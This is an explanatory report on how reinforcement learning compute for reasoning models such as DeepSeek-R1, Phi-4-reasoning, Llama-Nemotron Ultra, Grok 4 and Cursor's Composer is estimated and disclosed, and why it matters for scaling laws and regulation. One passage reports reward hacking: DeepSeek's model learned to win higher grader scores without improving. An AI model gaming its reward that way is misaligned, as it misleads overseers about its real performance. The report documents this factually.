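# Separate reporting of reinforcement learning and post-training compute for reasoning models

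## What is reinforcement learning compute in a reasoning model?

Reinforcement learning compute is the arithmetic used in the part of a language model's training where the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the first model is updated to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, get much of their skill from this training. Until 2024, people who counted compute could mostly ignore it, because most of the arithmetic went into pretraining, an earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. A single total described those models fairly well, but it describes a reasoning model less well because two developers can report the same total and have divided it quite differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

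Reinforcement learning (RL) is older than language models. Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that the systems that mastered chess and Go depended on it. Its use to teach general reasoning became public in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts o1-preview as the first reasoning model, though it says the model arguably had precursors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with a paper on its training, which let outsiders examine the process in some detail.

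### One model from start to finish

DeepSeek-R1 is old by late-2026 standards but still a convenient example. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found that most frontier developers had disclosed little about how they trained reasoning models, naming DeepSeek as the main exception. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the training stages in order, with batch sizes and hours of chip time.

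DeepSeek first pretrained a model named V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. It has learned a lot, including plenty of mathematics and code, but it tends to continue whatever text it is given, and it answers questions unreliably.

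Everything after pretraining is post-training, which comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on a small, selected set of questions with good answers attached. It learns the same way as in pretraining, by predicting the next token and adjusting its weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and learns from the scores they receive.

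DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from V3-Base. For R1-Zero, it applied RL directly to the base model, with no SFT. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was untidy and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek used SFT on a few thousand examples, then a round of RL, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, and then a final round of RL. A later edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a reason for that order. The first RL round sticks to reasoning tasks with rule-based scores because the skill is still fragile, and the last round can add softer judgements of quality once the reasoning is solid.

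The SFT rounds take little compute. The 800,000 examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek made two or three passes over them, which is still less than a thousandth of the number of tokens used to pretrain the base model.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on answers from R1-Zero that human annotators and another model had rewritten. The RL used to train R1-Zero therefore also contributed to R1, although R1 was not trained from R1-Zero's weights. DeepSeek's cost table includes both models in the total for R1, but another developer might leave out a model that only supplied training data.

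### One step of RL on one problem

R1-Zero's RL ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Guo and colleagues print part of a half-trained version's attempt at one problem, which is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The maths questions in the training set come with reference answers, and the answer to this one works out to (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

The model first writes sixteen separate attempts at the problem. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so one attempt may square both sides immediately and another may try a substitution. In the printed attempt, the model squares twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the start. The model has to generate all of this text, including the dead ends. DeepSeek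 allowed up to 32,768 tokens per rollout for most of the run and doubled the limit after step 8,200.

A grader, which can be a program or a model, then scores each rollout. For mathematics, it is a short program that finds the final answer in the place where the model must put it, compares it with the reference, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The quality of the reasoning does not affect this score. Rollouts that follow the required layout earn a separate reward of equal weight.

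The software then turns the scores into a signal. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all sixteen rollouts follow the required layout, so the layout reward cancels out, and four of them reach the right answer. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight update makes the tokens in the four correct rollouts more probable and those in the twelve wrong ones less probable. To keep a single update from moving the model too far, the training method caps the credit for a change in probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the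 model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

If all sixteen rollouts are right, or all sixteen are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore depends on a base model that can already solve the problem some of the time, and on questions near the edge of its ability. Patel and AJ describe this requirement in the training of Alibaba's Qwen models, where the questions had to be as hard as possible but still solvable by the model. Finding such questions takes repeated trial runs of the model, which also use compute, though they happen before the RL run itself.

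Then the cycle starts again with the changed weights and new questions. With 32 questions and sixteen rollouts each, one step consumes 512 rollouts, and the whole run consumed about 5.3 million. (In practice DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them up over sixteen updates, so some of the rollouts came from a slightly older version of the model.)

Some tasks have no reference answer. For code, the grader can run the program against tests. For an essay or advice, developers use a second model as the grader, and scoring then takes substantial compute. DeepSeek's helpfulness grader had the same architecture as R1, so scoring each rollout meant running it through another model of the same size. DeepSeek used model graders only in the last 400 steps of R1's final RL round, because the model learned to get higher scores without getting better, a failure known as reward hacking.

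RL compute, then, is the sum of what goes into generating the rollouts, scoring them and updating the weights.

### Units, and two ways to count

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training.

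Developers often report GPU-hours instead of FLOP. A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does. R1-Zero's RL used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Converting that to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the software achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts that share at 20% to 60% for language model training. Few developers publish this share for RL.

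Compute also depends on the model's size, but only on the parameters used to process each token. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only about 37 billion of them, called its active parameters.

From here there are two ways to estimate a training run:

- The token count method multiplies the active parameters N by the number of tokens D and a constant, giving about 2ND FLOP to generate or read the tokens and about 6ND to train on them.
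- The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and the share of peak speed achieved.

The constant of 6 comes from the two halves of a training pass. Running the model forward over a token takes about 2N FLOP, and working backward to find how each weight should change takes about 4N. For V3-Base, the token count method gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining.

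Both methods are harder to apply to RL. Patel and AJ call RL "inference heavy" (inference is running a model to produce output) because the model writes so many answers to each question. By the 2ND and 6ND rules, though, a token that the model both writes and learns from takes three times as much arithmetic in the update as in the writing. The label fits hardware time better than FLOP, since chips that generate text one token at a time tend to run well below their peak. Rule-based graders mostly run on ordinary processors and add almost nothing to the FLOP count, yet Guo and colleagues found them slow enough that they had to overlap grading with other work to hide the delay.

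### What outsiders want the number for

People outside the laboratory care about compute because it partly indicates what a model can do, and the best evidence for that comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's performance from its training compute, training data or number of parameters. The established scaling laws concern pretraining and predict only the model's loss, which measures its error when it guesses the next token in text it did not see in training. Loss falls smoothly as pretraining compute rises. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower loss.

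Few people outside a laboratory care about loss itself, so forecasters also predict scores on standard tests. They take models with known test scores and known loss or compute, and fit a curve that predicts the scores. This works passably for an average over many tests, but Erben and colleagues warn that compute is not a reliable predictor for any single task. Reasoning models add a further difficulty because RL trains them to produce right answers, not to lower their loss on ordinary text. A curve that runs from pretraining compute to loss, and from loss to test scores, therefore leaves out the effect of RL.

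Regulators also use the connection between compute and capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has to notify the Commission. A developer's declaration of its training compute substitutes for an examination that the recipient cannot yet make, or may never be able to make. A regulator may want to know about a model before it is finished, and compute is one of the few facts that a developer can estimate in advance. A rival state that had signed a treaty on AI could hardly expect to test the other side's models freely or see their weights, but it might be able to check a statement about how many chips were used and for how long.

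A regulator can check a developer's declared compute against other figures. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a token-based and a hardware-based estimate, so that a wide gap between them would prompt questions. They also suggest that the regulator investigate if a model does far better on tests than scaling laws would predict from its declared compute. RL makes this second check less reliable, because a developer that honestly declares its pretraining compute, and then improves the model a great deal with RL that it did not have to declare, will look just like one that lied about pretraining.

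Three questions remain. The first is how to count RL compute when a run mixes generation, grading and updates, and when one model's RL can supply another's training examples. Epoch AI found it ambiguous even what should count as "reasoning compute", given how much SFT contributes to some of these models. The second is what RL compute predicts, and whether RL follows its own scaling law. The third is what developers should have to disclose so that outsiders without access to a model can estimate its capabilities reasonably well.

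## How many operations does a reinforcement learning run take?

In the simplest RL run, the model generates each rollout once and trains on it once. Under the token count method, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so a run that produces D tokens takes about 8ND operations. For DeepSeek-R1, 8N is about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

This sum includes the forward pass twice. An update starts by running the finished text through the model again, because the backward pass needs intermediate results that generation software does not keep. *Jet-RL* (2026) also describes each update in an RL step as one forward and one backward pass.

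### Corrections to 8ND

Few runs are that simple. If the model writes T tokens in all, a fuller sum is

$$C \approx 2NT + 6N f K T + 2N_g T$$

Here f is the share of tokens that are used in an update, K is the number of updates that use each of those tokens, and N_g is the number of active parameters in any other model that reads the rollouts, such as a grader.

| Type of run | Operations per token written |
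|---|---|
| One update uses each rollout | 8N |
| The developer discards half the rollouts before the update | 5N |
| A grader as large as the model reads each rollout | 10N |
| Two updates use each rollout | 14N |

Developers often discard groups of rollouts that are all right or all wrong, a practice called dynamic sampling. In *BroRL* (2025), raising the number of rollouts per question let more questions pass the filter, so the run wasted less generated text. Discarding rollouts lowers the number of operations per token generated but raises the number per token trained on. If half the rollouts are discarded, each token in an update takes 10N operations, so an outsider who knows only the size of the updates and multiplies by 8N will underestimate the total by a fifth.

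Reusing rollouts adds the most operations. Each further update on the same text takes another 6N per token but doesn't require generating new text. DeepSeek used each of R1-Zero's rollouts once.

Each additional model that processes the rollouts adds 2N_g operations per token. DeepSeek's software runs every finished rollout through a reference copy of the model to compute the penalty that keeps R1-Zero from drifting, which raises the total from 8N to 10N before counting any grader. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplified, also trains a second network to predict the reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that network is usually about as large as the main model, so it could add as much as another 8N.

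The compute needed for grading varies a lot. R1's helpfulness grader judged only the closing summary of each rollout, while the safety grader judged the whole rollout. A grader that writes out reasoning before giving a score takes more compute, because it also uses 2N_g operations for each token it writes. Building a grader takes compute too. To make training data for the helpfulness grader, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair of answers four times.

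The token count leaves out some operations. DeepSeek sped up its rollouts with speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. The full model also does the arithmetic for wrong guesses, which never appear in the rollout. The method in *SRT* (2026) takes its guesses from the model's earlier answers to the same question, which tend to resemble the new ones.

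The formula 8ND leaves out most of the work of tool use, because ordinary processors run the code or search the database when a model calls a tool during a rollout. The model then reads the result as text, which takes 2N FLOP per token. Waiting for tools can also leave GPUs idle, which raises GPU-hours but not the FLOP count. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering tasks because testing each answer took so long.

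Most of these corrections change the constant by less than a factor of two. Errors in the token count can be far larger, as three published estimates show.

### Phi-4-reasoning-plus: tokens but no hours

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a small RL run at Microsoft. The run trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI read an average rollout length of about 10,000 tokens off a chart, which gives 460 million tokens, and multiplied by 6N FLOP per token to get about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

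The 6N operations per token cover only the updates. Generating the rollouts adds 2N per token, which raises the estimate to about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A more accurate average rollout length might change the estimate more than this. Microsoft capped rollouts at 31,744 tokens, so the total, 8ND, cannot exceed about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations for this run.

It is also unclear where the run ends. Microsoft's charts continue to step 125, but the company released the model from step 90 because it did best on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Counting the later steps would add almost 40% to the total.

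SFT took about 25 times as much compute as RL here. Abdin and colleagues trained on 16 billion tokens of examples, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the example answers, and a count of Phi's training compute leaves out any RL used to train o3-mini. Microsoft ran the RL on 32 H100 chips but did not publish the hours, so outsiders can't check the token count against the hardware.

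### Llama-Nemotron Ultra: hours but no tokens

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model, by compressing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and training it further. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) it gives the cost of the reasoning RL as about 140,000 H100-hours but does not give a total for tokens. Epoch AI therefore used the hardware method:

$$140{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

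The 0.3 is an assumption. Large pretraining runs tend to achieve 30% to 40% of peak speed, and Epoch AI warned that RL might differ. The estimate also depends on which peak speed is used. Nvidia generated rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can do at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and updated the model in 16-bit arithmetic, at half that speed. Using the 8-bit peak throughout, with the same hours and 30%, would give 3 × 10²³ operations.

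Nvidia also reports how fast the model wrote, which suggests that 30% is much too high. The best rate was 32 "tokens/s/GPU/prompt". The unit is ambiguous, but 72 machines of eight chips each were writing sixteen responses to each of 72 questions, so each chip probably produced 32 tokens per second (or 64, if the figure is the speed of a single response). At 2N, a token takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations to write. Each chip was therefore doing between 1.6 and 3.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 1% to 2% of its 8-bit peak.

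This puts a rough ceiling on the whole run. If the updates had taken no time and the chips had generated tokens at the higher rate for all 140,000 hours, they would have produced about 32 billion tokens, and 8ND would give 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, so the published estimate is too high by at least a factor of two.

Nvidia's run probably used each response in only one gradient update, which keeps the cost at 8N. Its description reports "2 gradient updates per rollout", but 72 questions with sixteen responses each make 1,152 responses, enough for two separate batches of 576. Using every response in both updates would cost 14N. The grader, a 70-billion-parameter model that compared each answer with a reference, would add about 7% if it processed every response in full, and less if it processed only the final answers.

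Before the RL, Nvidia pretrained the compressed model on another 88 billion tokens to repair it. This took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, probably more than the RL that produced the model's reasoning scores.

### Why writing is slower than training

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can compute with them. During an update, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens for each fetch. When the model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again to add one token to each rollout in progress.

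An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second but can read only about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. To reach its peak speed, it has to do roughly 600 operations for every byte it reads. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and is used in about two operations per rollout. With sixteen rollouts in progress, the chip does 32 operations per byte, around 5% of its peak. Reaching the peak would take about 300 rollouts at once, and in practice the chip also has to fetch the stored results for the text so far, which grow with every token. *SortedRL* (2026) also attributes the limit on rollout speed to loading the weights and these stored results.

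On the same hardware, the BroRL system produced 72.4 rollouts per second with large groups and 36.5 with groups of sixteen. Each rollout takes the same number of operations in both cases, so larger groups halve the chip time for generation without changing the FLOP count. Similarly, Nvidia made generation 1.8 times as fast by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit, and the token count method gives the same FLOP count before and after.

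Chips also sit idle during generation because rollouts differ in length and, in the usual arrangement, the update cannot start until the longest one is complete. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured such runs and found that the first chip to finish its share waited for about 76% of the generation phase. Moving weights between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model also takes time.

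In measurements from 2025 and 2026, generation took between about a quarter and more than 95% of training time. The share depends on model size, the task and how long scoring takes, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), but rollout length seems to account for much of the spread. On a model of 1.5 billion parameters, generation took at least half the training time in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) and 65% on average in SRT. In the History Rhymes runs, which allowed rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, it took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. At 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%.

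*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which covers two Cantonese-language models, is the most useful of these reports for counting operations because it breaks down the time in two successive RL stages. In the short first stage, generation took 37% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In the second stage, which had longer reasoning, generation took 81% and 87%. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. Scoring took very little time, using 0.003 hours over 150 steps in the first stage.

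These time shares show how far the two phases differ in speed. Suppose one update uses each rollout, so writing accounts for a quarter of the operations, and let s be writing's share of the time. The update phase then runs at least

$$\frac{0.75/(1-s)}{0.25/s} = \frac{3s}{1-s}$$

times as fast as the writing phase, in operations per second. For the two Cantonese models in the second stage, that is about 13 and 19 times. It is "at least" because some of the remaining time goes to loading and waiting, so the updates themselves take less than 1 − s.

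By the same reasoning, if updates reach a share u of the chip's peak and writing takes a share s of the time, the whole run averages at most (4/3)(1 − s)u of peak. With u at 30%, the average is below 8% when writing takes 81% of the time, and at most 2% when it takes 95%. A hardware estimate that uses the 30% figure from pretraining will therefore overstate the operations in a long-rollout RL run, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

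RL can also look large when measured in GPU-hours. In the Cantonese project, the second RL stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, while SFT, continued pretraining and preference tuning used 327 combined. Failed attempts used another 775.

### DeepSeek-R1: tokens and hours

DeepSeek is the only one of the three developers to have published enough for both methods, though not at first. In January 2025, Ege Erdil estimated the RL compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek's paper at the time did not give the number of rollouts per step, so he used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek model, which were 1,024 questions per step with 64 rollouts each. He estimated about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout from the paper's charts. That comes to about 2 trillion tokens, and 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the base model's pretraining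 compute.

(His 8 is a different 8. He counted 4N for writing, because V3's attention mechanism needs unusually heavy arithmetic on long texts, and 4N for the backward pass, with no second forward pass. Including that pass would give 10N.)

DeepSeek has since published its GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million H800-hours (the H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China). The shares in the last column are based on that estimate.

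| Stage | H800-hours | Share of pretraining hours |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating SFT data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

R1-Zero's RL is 20% of pretraining by the token estimate but 3.8% by hours, a fivefold gap. Slow token generation cannot explain this, because it would make RL's share of the hours larger than its share of the operations, and here it is smaller.

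The estimate is also too high for the chips DeepSeek used. At the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed for the H800, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, DeepSeek's 512 chips could have done at most 5.5 × 10²³ operations in 198 hours, which is less than the estimate. A faster version of the chip, with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵, would have had to run at 84% of that peak to match the estimate, far more than any developer achieves.

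So the token count must be wrong, and the fuller paper shows that the error is in the number of rollouts. R1-Zero used 5.3 million, at 512 per step, about a hundredth of the 524 million in Erdil's estimate, which assumed 65,536 per step. At his average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero generated about 21 billion tokens, for which 8ND gives 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. The true average was probably longer, since rollouts grew sharply once DeepSeek raised the length limit. An average of 8,000 would make the total 0.4% of pretraining. Even if every rollout had run to its limit, 8ND would give about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of Erdil's estimate.

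(DeepSeek's own figures do not quite agree with each other. It describes the run as 1.6 passes over the training questions, but 10,400 steps of 32 questions each would be nearly four passes over the roughly 88,000 reasoning questions it lists. If 1.6 is right, the run used fewer rollouts still.)

The corrected figure implies that the chips averaged only 1% to 2% of their peak, compared with 23% in V3's pretraining. An average that low is about what the timing studies would predict. With rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens, writing them takes over 95% of the time. If the updates ran at pretraining's 23%, the formula above gives an average of at most 1.5%.

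The length of each round supports the same conclusion. At 8,192 rollouts per round, the run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek's public service generated around 50 tokens per second, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, an average rollout of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, one that reaches the 32,768-token limit takes 11 minutes, and one that reaches the later limit of 65,536 takes 22 minutes. With only sixteen rollouts per chip, most of the chips probably spent much of each round waiting for a few very long answers. Memory speed may matter less here than for other models, because V3's attention mechanism leaves far less stored data to fetch. DeepSeek does not break its hours down by phase, and they may include testing or restarts, so the split between slow generation and waiting remains a guess.

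Two larger errors partly cancelled to leave the fivefold gap. Erdil's token count was around 100 times too high, and the share of peak speed he assumed for RL, which he took from pretraining, was around 20 times too high. (With an average length of 8,000 tokens, the errors are about 50 and 10 times.) He had named the batch size as his biggest uncertainty, though he suggested it might be off by a factor of two.

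Neither of his two checks on the estimate could have caught the problem. First, he multiplied 8,000 steps by 4,000 tokens and divided by 50 tokens per second, which gave seven to eight days. The run took just over eight, but this calculation doesn't depend on how many rollouts the model generates in parallel. Second, he priced the 2 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's public rates and got a cost similar to his own, which confirms the price per token but doesn't test the number of tokens.

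DeepSeek's other 41,000 hours are harder to convert into operations. They cover two rounds of RL for R1 and apparently the fine-tuning between them. DeepSeek gives 1,700 steps for the final round and no figure for the earlier one. The table also omits the trial runs DeepSeek did on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

If DeepSeek had published only the 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, an outsider using the hardware method with the 23% utilization from pretraining would have estimated about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 10 to 20 times the total calculated from the rollouts.

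## How large has reinforcement learning compute become beside pretraining?

R1-Zero's RL used between 0.2% and 0.4% as many operations as its pretraining, and 3.8% as many chip-hours. Thirteen months after DeepSeek released the model, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, announced that post-training one of its models had taken more compute than pretraining it. The public evidence for the growth in between is mostly short remarks by developers, few of which include a unit, and outsiders' interpretations of those remarks. Journalists have sometimes reported these interpretations as if the developers had stated them.

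### Small sums, then a tenfold jump

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every developer was still spending little on RL. He said that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to get "huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. Amodei knew Anthropic's spending but presumably not his rivals', and Epoch AI was unsure whether the $100,000 and $1 million figures described real models or only illustrated the point. DeepSeek's spending falls between those two figures. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cloud price that Epoch AI uses, the 147,000 hours used for R1 and R1-Zero cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.3 million for pretraining V3.

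During the livestream launch of its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final o3 had ten times the compute of the final o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered.

Epoch AI concluded that the chart's compute axis almost certainly covered RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored around 25%. If the axis covered all training, that version would have had a thousandth of o1's total compute, and a language model with so little pretraining should be very poor at competition mathematics. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 and stop their pretraining early. Saving copies of one model at successive points in its RL, after pretraining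 was complete, would produce the same kind of series with no extra effort.

A later claim about OpenAI's base models supports the same conclusion. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, o1 and o3 had the same pretraining compute, and o3's total could be ten times o1's only if o3's RL used at least nine times as much compute as all of o1's training. That would be a very large RL run for a time when Amodei was describing everyone's RL spending as small.

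The tenfold compute figure for o3 probably refers to reinforcement learning alone, but OpenAI never said so. *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, The Decoder's news summary of Epoch AI's article, attributes to OpenAI the claim that o3 took ten times as much "reasoning compute".

The chart also compares RL runs only with each other, not with pretraining. For that comparison, an outsider needs the size of o1's RL run. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a rough stand-in because the two models had similar test scores, but warned that o1 was probably larger. For R1 it used Erdil's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which was 50 to 100 times too high. The corrected figure implies about 10²² FLOP for o1's RL and 10²³ for o3's, or more if o1 was larger than R1. The Decoder reported that the RL stage of current models typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but R1 and Nvidia's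 Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the models that range was based on, both fall below it.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the post that announced it, the company wrote that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". The run had more than ten times the compute of earlier work. xAI credited new software that made training six times as efficient, and a large effort to collect problems with checkable answers in fields beyond mathematics and code. It gave no FLOP, no GPU-hours and no dates for the run.

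"Pretraining scale" could mean that the RL run used as many chips, chip-hours, or operations as pretraining. Matching pretraining in operations would have been hard. The Decoder puts Grok 3, the previous model, above 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If all 200,000 chips had the speed of an H100, the cluster would need about 19 days to do 10²⁶ operations at 30% of its peak, but about 290 days at 2%, the most that R1-Zero's chips reached. xAI launched the two models about five months apart. To match pretraining in that time, the RL run would have had to average at least 4% of peak on the whole cluster throughout, or run proportionally faster for a shorter period. A developer with good software might manage this, but the claim is much easier to accept if it refers to chip-hours.

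Three further claims about a factor of ten came out of the launch, and they measure different things:

- Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the figure to the company, and it fits xAI's post.
- Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model, according to R&D World. He had no obvious way of knowing his rivals' figures.
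- Musk said that training had grown by a factor of ten from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Musk's version is hard to reconcile with the post. If Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3 and ten times the total compute, its RL would have used about nine times as much compute as its pretraining, and "pretraining scale" would be a surprising understatement. The sixfold gain in efficiency adds another doubt, because developers sometimes count compute by what the older software would have needed to do the same work. If xAI did that here, a tenfold increase in RL would take less than twice the chip time.

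### Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, seen from outside

Other large developers were apparently well behind xAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. In its account, OpenAI put post-training first because each additional unit of compute did more good there, but could not yet scale post-training up to the size of GPT-4.5's whole run. Doing more post-training on a base as large as GPT-4.5 would also have run into limits of time and of compute for experiments. (With the experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 did.)

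Kourabi and Patel write that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "likely under 5%" of pretraining compute at launch. They add that Google increased it for Gemini 3, but think it is still small compared with other laboratories' post-training. They put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5% and describe most Chinese developers as being at an early stage of scaling RL. These are the beliefs of two industry analysts, who give no token counts or chip-hours that a reader could check. The percentages cover all post-training, so the share for RL alone would be somewhat lower.

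### Composer

Cursor has published the highest ratios. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026), Cursor says it built this coding model by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it used for Composer 1. It also says that post-training compute "even surpasses" the compute used to pretrain the base model. The post doesn't give a unit of compute or name the base model. If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must already have used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

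There is some reason to think that Composer 1.5's post-training compute was nearly all RL. Cursor's later summary of its progress says that Composer 2 "then added" continued pretraining, which is further next-token prediction training on an already pretrained model. If Composer 1.5 had little or no continued pretraining, Cursor's statement about its compute is the plainest by any of these developers that RL compute exceeded pretraining compute.

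Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor did not mention the base model in its first announcement, an omission that Cursor's Aman Sanger called "a miss". Moonshot confirmed its part in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, a short round of SFT and then large-scale RL, but does not break down the compute by stage.

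Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes a post in which Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's training. Sanger, also at Cursor, described the continued pretraining and RL as "a 4x scale-up". He may have meant that the finished model had four times the compute of its base, which would agree with Robinson, or that the RL was four times as large as Composer 1.5's, which would be a separate claim.

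Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that 85% of the compute for its next model went into "additional training and RL". That includes continued pretraining, so the share for RL alone is unknown. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as its predecessor, so the two models can be compared. Cursor's own training compute grew from about 3 times that of the base model to about 5.7 times, a factor of 1.9 if both shares use the same unit. Cursor increased the number of synthetic tasks in training 25-fold over the same interval, so the number of tasks would be a very poor proxy for compute here.

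The table sets these claims beside the runs whose compute is easier to estimate.

| Model | Date of figure | RL figure | Unit | Ratio to pretraining | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 6 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²² | FLOP | 0.2% to 0.4% | Outside estimate from DeepSeek's rollout count |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 2025 | 147,000 | H800-hours | 5.5% | DeepSeek for RL, Epoch AI for pretraining |
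| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2025 | about 5 × 10¹⁹ | FLOP | about 0.01% or less | Outside estimate, after Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | 140,000 | H100-hours | under 0.2% in FLOP | Nvidia for hours, outside estimate for the ratio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1 | unstated | unknown | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "pretraining scale" | unstated | about 1, if taken literally | xAI |
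| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2026 | all post-training | unstated | under 5% | Outside estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | all post-training | unstated | about 5% | Outside estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | 20 times Composer 1 | unstated | above 1 (all post-training) | Cursor |
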